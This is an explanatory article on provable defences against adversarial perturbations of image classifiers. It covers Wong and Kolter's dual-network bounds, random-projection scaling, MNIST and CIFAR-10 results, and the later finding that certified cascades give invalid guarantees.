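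The guarantee follows from the symmetry of the box. Suppose an adversary changes a correctly classified image x to x′, with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, so that the network predicts another class. The box of radius ε around x′ contains x. Because the network gives x and x′ different classes, no valid bound can prove that the whole box has one class, so the detector flags x′.

The argument relies on these conditions:

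- The detector uses the same norm as the adversary, and an ε at least as large.
- The network classifies the original image correctly.
- Algorithm 1 computes the limits around the received input x′, since the original is unknown.

The guarantee does not depend on how the network was trained, so it holds for any ReLU network and any new input. Training does affect how many harmless inputs the detector flags. For the robust MNIST network, 5.82% of the clean test images lack a proof of correct classification, including the 1.80% that are misclassified. The detector therefore falsely flags the other 4.02%, which are correctly classified, and it may also flag some of the misclassified images. For the ordinary network, the detector is useless because it flags every correctly classified image.

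An adversary can also cause false alarms on purpose. The box around x′ can extend as far as 2ε from x. So even if the network is provably safe within ε of x, a perturbation that leaves the prediction unchanged may bring x′ close enough to another class for the detector to flag it.

### The largest certifiable perturbation

Instead of fixing ε in advance, one can find the largest ε for which the proof still holds for a given input, meaning that J_ε is non-negative for every rival class. This value is a lower bound on the distance from the input to the nearest adversarial example.

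Wong and Kolter search for the point where J_ε reaches zero with Newton's method. At each step it computes J and its derivative with respect to ε, then moves to the point where a straight line with that slope would cross zero:

ε ← ε − J_ε / (dJ_ε/dε).

The limits, the slopes and the set of unstable units all depend on ε, so each step has to rerun Algorithm 1 and differentiate through it. In the three-unit network from earlier, all the limits grow in proportion to ε and the fixed slopes stay at ½, which gives J_ε = 0.75 − ε. Starting from ε = 1, where J is −0.25, Newton's method reaches the answer of 0.75 in one step. This network is safe for every ε, so the maximum of 0.75 comes entirely from the relaxation. In a larger network, J_ε is generally not a straight line, and the search takes several steps. A positive J at any ε proves safety for that ε, whether or not the search converges.

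On MNIST, the largest certifiable ε was about 0.007 for the ordinary network and about 0.1 for the robust one. With 256 grey levels per pixel, these are changes of roughly 2 and 25 levels.

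## Scaling up: residual networks and random projections

Wong and Kolter's MNIST classifier had 4,804 hidden units in a simple chain of layers. Classifiers for harder images are much larger, and many have connections that skip over layers. Algorithm 1 handles both features poorly, because its computation grows quadratically with the number of hidden units and its matrix products assume that each layer feeds only the next one. Wong, Kolter, Frank Schmidt and Jan Hendrik Metzen addressed both problems in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018). They split the dual network into interchangeable pieces, one for each operation, and replaced the most demanding sums with random estimates during training.

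### Dual layers

The original derivation covered a chain of linear maps and ReLUs, while the new one covers any sequence of operations in which each can use the outputs of all earlier ones. As before, every equation in the network gets a multiplier, and adding the multiplied equations to the margin gives a lower bound. This bound splits into separate small problems, one for each vector of values in the network.

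Suppose an operation turns a vector a into g(a). Let ω be the multiplier that arrives at g(a) from the output side, and let ν be the multiplier that the dual network passes back to a. The operation then lowers the bound by

max over a of [ωᵀg(a) − νᵀa].

This maximum is a value of a conjugate function. (The conjugate of a function f at a point y is the largest value of yᵀx − f(x) over all x.) A dual layer consists of a rule that computes ν from ω, together with an upper limit h on the maximum. Chaining the rules from output to input gives the whole dual network, and the bound on the margin is

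J = −ν̂₁ᵀx − ε‖ν̂₁‖_* − Σh.

Here ν̂₁ is the multiplier that reaches the input, ‖·‖_* is the dual norm (the ℓ1 norm if the perturbation set is an ℓ∞ box), and the sum runs over all operations. If h is larger than necessary, J is weaker but still valid. Anyone can therefore add a new operation by finding any valid h for it.

| Operation on a | Multiplier passed back | Limit h | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
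| Linear: Wa + b | ν = Wᵀω | ωᵀb | exact |
| ReLU: max(a, 0) | ν = Dω | −Σℓ[ν]₊ over unstable units | relaxed |
| Skip: a enters Wa + b and also a later sum | ν = Wᵀω + ω′ | ωᵀb | exact |

For a linear map, the maximum is ωᵀb plus the largest value of (Wᵀω − ν)ᵀa. Since a can be any vector, the maximum is finite only if ν = Wᵀω, in which case it equals ωᵀb.

The ReLU is the only entry that introduces looseness, because its maximum is taken over the triangle instead of the ReLU's graph. Its matrix D has the usual diagonal entries 0, 1 and u/(u − ℓ). At an unstable unit with ν = u/(u − ℓ) · ω, the expression equals −ℓν everywhere on the triangle's upper line and 0 at the origin. Their maximum is −ℓ[ν]₊, the same relaxation term as in the original dual network.

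### Skip connections

A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks that add their own input to their output. The block's input takes two routes forward, one through the block's layers and one straight to the sum. The dual network sends the multiplier at the sum, ω′, backward along both routes and adds the two results at the block's input. Backpropagation adds gradients in the same way when a network uses one value twice.

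A block with a single input x in [−1, 1] and output x − max(0, x) shows why the order of operations matters. To find the lowest output, the backward pass starts from −1. The skip connection returns −1. The other route has a weight of −1, so the ReLU receives 1 and, with slope ½, passes back ½. The sum is ν̂₁ = −½, and the ReLU contributes ℓ[ν]₊ = −½. The bound is therefore J = −½ − ½ = −1, the exact minimum.

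Bounding the two routes separately would give −2, because x and −max(0, x) can each be −1, though not for the same x. The dual network adds the multipliers before it takes an absolute value, so the opposing effects of x can cancel.

### Batch normalisation and other activations

To make training more stable, batch normalisation subtracts the mean μ over the current batch of images from each unit's pre-activation, divides by the standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the result for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch, which the theory does not cover. At test time, μ and σ are constants, so the operation is an affine map and uses the linear dual layer. As a heuristic, Wong and colleagues also treat the batch's μ and σ as constants during training.

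Although this dual layer is exact, Wong and colleagues found that batch normalisation makes the overall bound looser, even though it may help training converge. It moves pre-activations towards zero, where the ReLU relaxation is loosest. For an interval of width 2 centred on zero, the largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line is 0.5. The gap is 0.18 for the interval [−0.2, 1.8], and [0, 2] needs no relaxation.

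They also derive a dual layer for the hardtanh, an activation that equals its input between −1 and 1 and is constant on either side of that range. If ℓ < −1 and u > 1, the upper line runs from (ℓ, −1) through (1, 1) with slope 2/(1 − ℓ), and the lower line runs from (−1, −1) to (u, 1) with slope 2/(u + 1). The sign of ω determines which line applies. If u = −ℓ, the slopes are equal and the dual layer is linear, like that of a ReLU with fixed slopes.

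For tanh, sigmoid and max pooling, Wong and colleagues refer readers to formulas by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues. A conference reviewer pointed out that all the paper's experiments used ReLU networks, so the claim to cover other activations is supported only by derivations.

### Building the dual automatically

Automatic differentiation software uses the chain rule to combine derivative rules for individual operations, so it can differentiate any network built from those operations. Wong and colleagues' AutoDual algorithm combines dual layers in a similar way. The user supplies an ordinary network, and the program constructs its dual while computing bounds on the hidden units.

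AutoDual generalises Algorithm 1. It starts from the identity matrix at the input, creates one dual layer at a time, and passes all the stored terms through it. It then uses these terms to compute the bounds on the next layer. As with Algorithm 1, a single forward pass is enough to compute the bounds only if every dual layer is linear.

To save time, the program ignores absent connections, which are most of the possible ones in a typical network, and computes bounds only where an operation such as a ReLU requires them. It can also start a term from a matrix smaller than the identity, such as the single vector used for each layer's biases.

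### The two expensive terms

AutoDual makes the method more general but no faster. Nearly all the computation still goes into the perturbation term ‖ν̂₁‖₁ and the relaxation terms Σℓ[ν]₊, which require one vector per input coordinate and one per unstable unit, respectively.

The pass through the dual network is linear, so sending in a single vector of ones at the input gives the column sums of ν̂₁, one for each unit. This method can't give the sums of absolute values, because those depend on the sign of every entry.

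### Estimating a norm with Cauchy variables

Wong and colleagues avoid computing the entries by using random numbers instead of ones as inputs. They draw the numbers from the standard Cauchy distribution, which has the bell-shaped density 1/(π(1 + t²)) and tails so heavy that it has no mean.

If C₁ and C₂ are independent standard Cauchy variables, then 3C₁ − 4C₂ has the same distribution as 7C, where C is a single standard Cauchy variable. The 7 is the ℓ1 norm of (3, −4). This follows from the distribution's characteristic function, the mean of exp(isC), which is exp(−|s|). For a sum of independent variables, the characteristic functions multiply:

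exp(−3|s|) · exp(−4|s|) = exp(−7|s|).

Likewise, for any vector v, multiplying each entry by its own Cauchy variable and adding the results gives ‖v‖₁ · C. With normally distributed variables G, the squares of the coefficients would add instead, so 3G₁ − 4G₂ would behave like 5G, where 5 is the Euclidean length of (3, −4).

One random sum gives an unreliable estimate of ‖v‖₁, since C could be 0.1 or 50. But half of all Cauchy values lie between −1 and 1, so the median of |C| is 1 and the median of ‖v‖₁ · |C| is ‖v‖₁. The estimate is therefore the median absolute value of r such sums, each with fresh random weights. Averaging the absolute values would not work, because their mean is infinite. *Linear Dimension Reduction* (2019) credits Indyk with this use of the sample median. According to Li, Hastie and Church (2007), in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l1*,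 linear estimators can't recover ℓ1 distances from such projections without large errors, so some nonlinear step is needed.

In the dual network, the r random vectors replace the identity matrix at the input. Each layer multiplies them by the usual matrices DᵢWᵢᵀ. Every unit then has r numbers, and their median absolute value estimates the ℓ1 norm of that unit's column in ν̂₁.

The network with three hidden units shows the procedure. Its inputs are both 0 with ε = 1, and its output is r + s − t + 0.75, where the letters are the outputs of the hidden units. Suppose that three random vectors come out as in the left column below:

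| Random vector | Unit r | Unit s | Unit t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −2.0) | −1.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| (−1.5, −0.4) | −1.9 | −1.1 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| (3.0, 0.8) | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Median absolute value | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Exact ℓ1 norm | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first unit's pre-activation is x₁ + x₂, so its entry for the first vector is 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4. All the slopes are ½, so each output entry is half the sum of the first two units' entries minus half the third unit's entry.

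Some of the estimates are too high, and the one for unit r is too low. It puts this unit's pre-activation between −1.9 and 1.9, but the input (1, 1) produces a pre-activation of 2.

### The relaxation terms

The relaxation terms contain positive parts instead of absolute values, but the identity [a]₊ = (|a| + a)/2 connects the two. Since ℓ is negative at every unstable unit, ℓ|ν| = −|ℓν|, and the sum over a layer's unstable units becomes

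Σℓ[ν]₊ = ½(−Σ|ℓν| + Σℓν).

The first sum on the right is the ℓ1 norm of the vector with entries ℓν. To estimate it, Wong and colleagues draw r Cauchy vectors at the layer in question, multiply each unstable unit's entry by its ℓ, set the entries of stable units to zero, and send the vectors forward. The second sum is linear, so they can compute it exactly by sending forward one extra vector with ℓ at unstable units and 0 elsewhere.

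The same two sums also give the relaxation term for the opposite limit:

Σℓ[−ν]₊ = ½(−Σ|ℓν| − Σℓν).

For the three-unit network's output, ν = (½, ½, −½) and ℓ = (−2, −2, −1), so the entries of ℓν are −1, −1 and ½. The entries sum to −1.5 and their absolute values to 2.5. The formulas give −2 for the upper limit and −½ for the lower one, which matches the exact computation with Algorithm 1.

A relaxation term is never positive, but its estimate can be. If the median came out at 1 instead of 2.5, the estimated term for the lower limit would be ½(−1 + 1.5) = 0.25, and the relaxation would appear to tighten the bound.

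Implementations should follow the derivation in the appendix of the paper by Wong and colleagues. The corresponding formula in the main text gives stable units the weight u/(u − ℓ) and unstable units the weight 0, but the term should include only the unstable units. The formula also omits a factor of ℓ.

### What the estimates guarantee

Each estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high. When r is large, its standard deviation is approximately π/(2√r) times the true norm, by the usual formula for the error of a sample median. This gives 22% for 50 projections and 16% for 100. It gives 50% for 10 projections, but the formula is only a rough guide for so few. Wong and colleagues measured the errors on an untrained convolutional layer and a robustly trained one. On both layers, the errors were roughly normally distributed and shrank as the number of projections grew, with no degenerate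 cases.

A limit that is too narrow can make an unstable unit look stable, and then the computed J may exceed the true minimum margin. The random version of J is therefore not a guaranteed lower bound, and a positive value does not prove that the true minimum margin is positive.

The reviewer who asked about other activations also objected that an estimated lower bound is not a lower bound, and that the title should promise "statistical guarantees" instead of provable defences. The objection is right about the training loss, but it does not apply to a certificate that uses the exact norms. Wong and colleagues point out that exact evaluation is possible at test time, when the computer doesn't have to store gradients. After their rebuttal, the reviewer agreed that test-time evaluation did not need the estimates but still asked for more emphasis on the probabilistic part.

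The guarantee for a finished network doesn't depend on how its weights were found. If training with estimates produces poor weights, the exact test will give a high certified error. According to the documentation for Wong and colleagues' released code, copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the robust loss computes exact norms unless the user selects the median estimator and sets a number of projections.

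The errors are tolerable in training because a useful direction for changing the weights matters more there than a valid bound. Gradient descent already works with noisy gradients from small batches, and drawing new random vectors at each step keeps the errors from always pushing in the same direction. The median also saves memory because, for each norm, the gradient flows back only through the median entry rather than all r entries.

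### Limits that hold with high probability

For networks that may be too large for the exact bound even at test time, Wong and colleagues describe certificates that are correct with a chosen probability, such as 99%. These certificates replace the median with the geometric mean of the k absolute values, another estimator from Li and colleagues. The geometric mean works because C and 1/C have the same distribution, so log|C| is symmetric around zero and the factors C tend to cancel in a long product.

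The estimate has to be above the true norm, so they divide it by 1 − ρ for some tolerance ρ between 0 and 1. With L = log(1 − ρ), the probability that the enlarged estimate is still too low is at most exp(−k·q), where

q = (2L/π) · arctan(2L/π) − ½ log(1 + (2L/π)²).

A certificate requires many estimates to hold at once. If there are N estimates and the overall failure probability may be at most δ, it is enough for each estimate to fail with probability at most δ/N, since the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the individual chances. To make each failure this unlikely, Wong and colleagues use the largest of m independent geometric means as the estimate. This maximum is too low only if all m means are too low, so each mean may be too low with probability up to (δ/N)^(1/m).

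On the MNIST network, each unit in the first hidden layer needs one estimate, for its perturbation term. Units in the second layer need two, because of the relaxation term for the first layer, and units in the third need three. The layers have 3,136, 1,568 and 100 units, so

N = 3,136 + 2 · 1,568 + 3 · 100 = 6,572.

With δ = 0.01 and m = 10, each geometric mean may fail with probability 0.26. Wong and colleagues achieve this with k = 200 and ρ = 0.22, which enlarges every norm by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.22), or about 1.28. Taking the largest of ten estimates enlarges the norms further.

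This calculation requires 2,000 random vectors for the perturbation term alone, but MNIST images have only 784 input coordinates, so 784 vectors would give the exact norm. Including the relaxation terms raises the total for the exact computation to only about 900 vectors, because a network of this architecture trained on the dual bound had an average of 121 unstable units per image.

The example uses more projections than it needs. By the tail formula, k = 200 and ρ = 0.22 give a failure probability of about 0.08, well below the permitted 0.26. Using 108 projections per estimator would be enough, though that still makes 1,080 vectors in total. The method is more useful on very large networks, because the number of vectors grows only with the logarithm of N/δ. About 1,700 vectors would be enough for ten million estimates at the same δ and ρ.

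The argument also has a gap if the same random vectors pass through every layer, as they do in training. The tail formula applies to a vector v chosen independently of the random vectors. From the second hidden layer onwards, however, the columns of ν̂₁ contain the slopes u/(u − ℓ), which depend on limits that the algorithm estimated with those same random vectors. Drawing fresh vectors for each layer's limits would restore independence but require more computation.

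### What the projections save

In training with 50 projections, the MNIST network needs 50 random vectors for the perturbation term and 51 vectors for each of the three hidden layers' relaxation terms, 203 in all. The exact method may need as many as 5,588. More important, the total stays at 203 if the layers become wider, so for a fixed number of layers, the computation grows in proportion to the size of the network, as in ordinary training. Each additional layer adds its own set of vectors.

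Wong and colleagues timed the projections on the same 3 × 3 convolutional layer where the exact method had run out of memory near 50,000 hidden units. They used ten MNIST-sized images and added filters to increase the number of hidden units. The time grew linearly, by about 0.23 microseconds per hidden unit, and reached 0.96 seconds at 4,202,240 units.

They then trained networks of three sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The small one is Wong and Kolter's MNIST architecture. The large one doubles the number of convolutional layers to four (two with 32 filters, then two with 64) and follows them with a pair of 512-unit fully connected layers. The ResNet's four residual blocks have 16, 16, 32 and 64 filters. With 50 projections, training took the following times:

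| Model | Dataset | Hidden units | Parameters | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | MNIST | 4,804 | 166,406 | 74 |
| Large | MNIST | 28,064 | 1,974,762 | 667 |
| ResNet | MNIST | 82,536 | 3,254,562 | 2,174 |
| Small | CIFAR-10 | 6,244 | 214,918 | 48 |
| Large | CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 2,466,858 | 466 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 107,496 | 4,214,850 | 1,685 |

On CIFAR-10, the large network has ten times as many hidden units as the small one and takes about ten times as long to train. If training time grew quadratically, it would take a hundred times as long. The ResNet takes about twice as long per hidden unit as the large network, which is consistent with the extra computation its additional layers need. Training the CIFAR-10 ResNet for 60 epochs would take about 28 hours.

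Ten projections reduce the time further. Training the small MNIST network then took less than a minute per epoch and used less than 700 MB of memory on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Wong and Kolter's original method needed gigabytes of memory and hours of training for the same architecture.

These networks were more than ten times as large as any that researchers had certified before, according to Wong and colleagues. They concede it is ironic for a paper about scaling to stop at CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide. Researchers still could not certify networks for ImageNet, the much larger collection that was the standard test of image classifiers.

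### Single networks on MNIST

The MNIST training used Adam with batches of 50 images. The perturbation size rose from 0.01 to its final value over the first 20 epochs, and then the learning rate halved every 10 epochs until epoch 60. These are the 2018 results for single networks:

| MNIST network | ε | Certified error | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, exact norms in training | 0.1 | 4.48% | 1.26% |
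| Small, 50 projections | 0.1 | 4.99% | 1.37% |
| Large, 50 projections | 0.1 | 3.67% | 1.08% |
| Small, 50 projections | 0.3 | 43.10% | 14.87% |
| Large, 50 projections | 0.3 | 45.66% | 12.61% |

At ε = 0.1, the projections raise the small network's certified error by half a percentage point, or 51 test images. However, they also make it practical to train a larger network, which has a lower certified error than the small network has without projections.

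The small network trained with exact norms also has a lower certified error than Wong and Kolter's original, 4.48% compared with 5.82%. The two networks have the same architecture and use the same kind of bound, so the improvement must come from how the new one was trained, for example the different ε schedule or the falling learning rate. This improvement accounts for 1.34 points of the 2.15-point difference between the original network and the new large one.

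The results are less favourable at ε = 0.3. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* lists a certified error of 35.03% for the small architecture, trained on the dual bound at this ε. With projections the error is 43.10%, and the large network does worse still. Noise in the estimates may partly explain this, since the perturbation and relaxation terms are larger at this ε, but the other training settings may also have differed.

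Wong and colleagues also compared error curves during training for different numbers of projections at ε = 0.1. Using fewer projections made little difference to the test error and narrowed the gap between training and test error. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which forces the network to handle more variation. The effect resembles other regularisation that adds noise during training.

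Widening a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer reduced certified error from 6.51% at the narrowest width to 4.79% at eight times that width. Error rose to 5.27% when the network was 16 times as wide as the narrowest, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Adding depth helped more. Tripling the number of convolutional layers in a network that had two, with 8 and 16 filters, reduced certified error from 5.28% to 4.20%.

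### Single networks on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues switched to plain stochastic gradient descent and raised ε from 0.001 over the first 20 epochs. The two perturbation sizes correspond to changes of 2 and 8 levels out of 255 in each colour value:

| CIFAR-10 network | Certified error, ε = 2/255 | Clean error | Certified error, ε = 8/255 | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 52.75% | 38.91% | 79.25% | 72.24% |
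| Large | 46.59% | 31.28% | 83.43% | 80.56% |
| ResNet | 46.11% | 31.72% | 78.22% | 71.33% |

In 2018, a single ResNet's certified error of 46.11% at 2/255 was a large improvement on the best earlier result, 80% from Dvijotham and colleagues. The residual connections contributed little, since the ResNet beats the large network by only half a percentage point, although it has 72% more hidden units and takes 3.6 times as long to train.

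At ε = 8/255, the ResNet is provably correct on fewer than 22% of the test images, compared with 10% for a network that gives every image the same class. It misclassifies 71% of the unaltered images. At the same ε, the best network trained against attacks had an error of 53% under the attacks known at the time. That 53% is not a proven upper bound, but it is much lower than even the ResNet's error on unaltered images.

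At this ε, the large network does worse than the small one on both altered and unaltered images. By 2018, random projections had made it possible to train much larger networks on the dual bound, but at large perturbations the bound kept those networks from benefiting from their size.

### Euclidean perturbations

If the adversary's perturbation is limited in Euclidean length, the perturbation term in the dual network uses ‖ν̂₁‖₂ instead of ‖ν̂₁‖₁. A sum of a vector v's entries with independent standard normal weights has variance ‖v‖₂², so normal random vectors can replace Cauchy vectors in this term. The relaxation terms are sums of absolute values for any perturbation set, so estimating them still requires Cauchy vectors.

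Wong and colleagues chose Euclidean limits that give a ball of roughly the same volume as the earlier boxes, using the conversion ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞ for an input with d coordinates. For MNIST, this converts ε∞ = 0.1 to ε₂ = 1.58. For CIFAR-10 they use ε₂ = 36/255, which matches d = 1,024, the number of pixels in an image. But the adversary can change three colour values in each pixel. Counting all of them gives d = 3,072 and a limit of about 63/255, so the adversary they use is weaker than the conversion implies.

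| Network | MNIST, ε₂ = 1.58: certified error | Clean error | CIFAR-10, ε₂ = 36/255: certified error | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, exact norms | 56.48% | 11.86% | – | – |
| Small, projections | 56.32% | 13.11% | 53.73% | 44.72% |
| Large, projections | 55.47% | 11.88% | 49.40% | 40.24% |
| ResNet, projections | – | – | 48.04% | 38.80% |

The projections did not reduce certified accuracy on MNIST in this setting. But the certified error is more than ten times as high for the Euclidean ball as for the box of similar volume, because the ball allows more damaging changes. The box lets each pixel change by only a tenth of its range, while a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.58 can turn two pixels from black to white. That length is also about half the distance between the two closest digits in the dataset, which Wong and colleagues put at no less than 3.24.

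## Cascades of certified networks

Wong and colleagues attribute the unused capacity of their larger networks to the perturbation term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, which acts as a penalty on the weights. To compensate, they train a cascade of networks, each on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. This lowered the reported certified error in all their experiments, but later work showed that the cascade's certificates are invalid.

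### The bound as a weight penalty

In a network with one hidden layer, ν̂₁ = −W₁ᵀD₂W₂ᵀc. The perturbation term is therefore ε times the ℓ1 norm of a product that includes both weight matrices, and it grows with the weights. Like other ℓ1 penalties, it favours exact zeros. Filters of zeros and units that are always off add nothing to it. Wong and Kolter had already seen such zeros in their MNIST network, and Wong and colleagues report them even in high-capacity networks.

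Some of this pressure is justified, since the term is exact in an affine network. Over-regularisation begins when the bound charges for damage that no input can cause. The three-unit network from earlier shows this if we multiply its output weights by a number B > 0, so that the margin is B(r + s − t) + 0.75. At the input (0, 0) the true minimum is 0.75 for every B and every ε, but the fixed-slope bound is

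J = 0.75 − Bε.

Training on this example pushes B towards zero, although the three units do no harm here and raise the margin to 0.75 + B at the input (1, 0). Half of the loss Bε comes from the perturbation term and half from the third unit's relaxation term, which Wong and colleagues do not mention in their explanation.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* contains independent evidence that Wong and colleagues' method may over-regularise networks. Its experiment tracked the size of the weights in the second convolutional layer of a small MNIST network as ε rose steadily from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs of training. Under Wong and colleagues' method the weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they shrank slightly while the certified error climbed. Under CROWN-IBP the weights kept growing, and the certified error did not rise much. The paper only conjectures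 over-regularisation, and results from one layer of one network are not enough to establish it. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) finds strong regularisation under interval training too, so the problem is not limited to the dual bound. *CTBENCH* (2024) finds that reducing this regularisation helps mainly at small ε.

### Building and using a cascade

The training procedure is a loop:

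1. Train a network on the robust loss.
2. Remove the training examples that it certifies.
3. Train a new network on the examples that remain, and repeat.

At test time, the cascade tries the networks in order and returns the label from the first one that certifies the input. If none does, the cascade returns "no certificate". Every network is still heavily regularised but has fewer examples to handle.

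The removal step checks that the network's prediction is constant over the box, regardless of whether it is correct. An example that the first network certifies with the wrong label therefore also leaves the training set. This matches the test procedure, in which later networks cannot correct such a mistake.

Anyone implementing the cascade has to correct the pseudocode in the appendix. In the main text, a positive J rules out a rival label, but the pseudocode returns a label when J < 0 for every rival. Its removal step keeps the examples with J > 0 for every rival, which are the ones it should remove under the main text's convention. Reversing the sign is not enough, because the step would then also drop examples with some rivals ruled out and others still open. The next network should train on every example for which J ≤ 0 for at least one rival.

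### The reported errors

The table gives the 2018 results for cascades, with the change from the corresponding single network in percentage points:

| Cascade | ε | Certified error | Change | Clean error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.1 | 3.13% | −1.86 | 3.13% | +1.76 |
| MNIST, large | 0.1 | 3.42% | −0.25 | 3.18% | +2.10 |
| MNIST, small | 0.3 | 33.64% | −9.46 | 33.64% | +18.77 |
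| MNIST, large | 0.3 | 41.62% | −4.04 | 35.24% | +22.63 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 2/255 | 39.35% | −13.40 | 39.35% | +0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 2/255 | 38.84% | −7.75 | 36.08% | +4.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 2/255 | 36.41% | −9.70 | 35.93% | +4.21 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 8/255 | 71.71% | −7.54 | 71.71% | −0.53 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 8/255 | 79.24% | −4.19 | 79.14% | −1.42 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 8/255 | 70.95% | −7.27 | 70.77% | −0.56 |

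For the ResNet at 2/255, certified error fell from 46.11% to 36.41%, while clean error rose from 31.72% to 35.93%. The largest improvement was for Euclidean perturbations on MNIST, where the cascade of small networks trained with exact norms cut certified error from 56.48% to 24.42%. Wong and colleagues write that clean error increases throughout the cascade, but in their results at 8/255 it fell slightly for all three architectures.

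Several rows have identical certified and clean errors. The pseudocode produces this result if "no certificate" counts as a mistake, because the cascade then gives a correct answer only when it has a certificate. In the rows where the two errors differ, the cascade must sometimes have returned a correct label without a certificate.

### Two valid certificates, two labels

Each certificate applies to one fixed network. The cascade also selects which network to use, and this selection depends on the input, which the adversary controls.

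Consider an example with two classes, ε = 1, and a single number x as the input. Network A gives class 1 a margin of x over class 0, and network B gives it a margin of x − 3. Both networks are affine, so their bounds are exact and any failure comes only from the cascade.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | class 1, certified (margin at least 0.5) | not consulted | class 1, certified |
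| 0.5 | class 1, not certified (margin as low as −0.5) | class 0, certified (margin at most −1.5) | class 0, certified |

The inputs 0.5 and 1.5 are 1 apart, so an adversary may change either into the other. A's proof at 1.5 is correct, and A also gives class 1 at 0.5. But A cannot certify its prediction at 0.5, so the cascade moves on to B, which certifies the opposite label.

This cascade certifies every input, because A covers those below −1 or above 1 and B covers the rest. But the label changes at x = 1, so inputs just on either side of that point cannot both be safe from a perturbation of size 1.

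Mangal, Wang and colleagues proved the general result in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022). They start with an input that only the second network certifies and move it to a point where the first network certifies a different label. They conclude that published certified accuracies for cascades are not valid. They presented the work as a poster at ICLR 2023, and Wong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

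### Attacks on the released cascades

Mangal and colleagues also attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. Their attack, CasA, first lists the networks that disagree with the cascade's label at x. A network that agrees cannot certify a different label at a nearby x′, because the certificate would also cover x. For each listed network, CasA uses PGD to look for an x′ that this network certifies and the earlier ones do not. It always tries the last network too, because in Mangal and colleagues' version the cascade returns the last network's label when no network certifies the input.

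Running the dual network at every step is slow, so the attack uses the gaps between class scores as a stand-in for the certificates. On one MNIST cascade this cut the time for 32 images from 4.34 minutes to 0.06. These are some of the results, converted from accuracies to errors:

| Cascade | Perturbation | Cascade's "certified" error | Error under CasA | Certified error of the best single network |
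|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, exact norms | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 3.67% | 88.83% | 4.46% |
| MNIST, large | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 34.50% | 90.35% | 41.98% |
| CIFAR-10, large | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 35.13% | 41.85% | 47.35% |
| CIFAR-10, large | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.17% | 82.85% | 83.96% |
| MNIST, small, exact norms | ℓ2, 1.58 | 24.42% | 56.54% | 56.48% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 41.35% | 43.32% | 48.35% |

(The released networks do not always reproduce the published figures. The large CIFAR-10 cascade at 2/255 has a nominal certified error of 35.13% here and 38.84% in the 2018 paper.)

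In all 15 cascades that Mangal and colleagues tested, the error under attack exceeds the supposedly certified error, which could not happen if the certificates were valid. MNIST is the extreme case, probably because the first network certifies about 95% of the digits at ε = 0.1. Later networks train only on the remaining digits and may mislabel easy digits, so the attacker only has to push an easy digit to a point that the first network cannot certify.

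In the results table of Mangal and colleagues, only 7 of the 15 cascades have lower accuracy under attack than the certified accuracy of their best single network, and none of the 7 is on CIFAR-10. They overstate this finding when they write that it almost always holds. The CIFAR-10 cascades may be more robust than a single network, but a stronger attack could also lower their accuracy, and no proof rules this out.

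The attack results also depend on what happens when no network certifies the input. Under the original pseudocode, the cascade abstains, so an attacker can't exploit the last network's uncertified label. Any label the cascade returns at x′ comes with a certificate that covers x, so at least one network gives x the same label. If all the networks classify x correctly, the attacker can cause an abstention but never a wrong label. The usual definition of certified error still counts an abstention as an error, so this rule does not make the published figures valid.

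The best-known figure, 36.41% for the CIFAR-10 ResNets at 2/255, was not tested with the attack because the public code contains only one network from that cascade, but the same objection applies. The figure does show that for 63.59% of the test images, the first network to certify the clean image correctly classifies every point in the box around it. This would limit the adversary's success only if the system chose the network using the clean image and kept it after the attack. The valid 2018 guarantees for these settings come from single networks and are 46.11% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 3.67% on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

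### Sound combinations

Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting instead. The label with the most votes wins, and it receives a certificate only if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival.

Certified networks predict the same label throughout the box. In the worst case, every uncertified network switches to the strongest rival label, and the condition ensures that the original winner still wins. In the example with A and B, equal votes give no certificate at either 1.5 or 0.5.

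Voting can, in principle, certify more examples than any single network. Suppose three networks each certify 50 of 100 examples correctly, and exactly two of them cover each of the first 75. A majority vote then certifies 75 examples. Wong and colleagues' networks overlap far less than this, because each one trained on what its predecessors could not certify. With equal votes, the MNIST cascade in the first row of the attack results certifies 0.01% of the test images. When Mangal and colleagues learned the weights from data, the first network usually received nearly all the weight, and the result was usually the same as using that network alone.

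They also trained three networks separately on the full training set. These networks overlapped too much, and voting again brought no real gain. But when they scored these networks as a cascade, the unsound method gave a certified error of 44.51% for small CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, close to the 43.35% for the released sequence of five. On MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations, the separately trained networks scored slightly better than the released ones. In these cases, much of the apparent improvement comes from having several chances to certify each image, even without training on the difficult examples.

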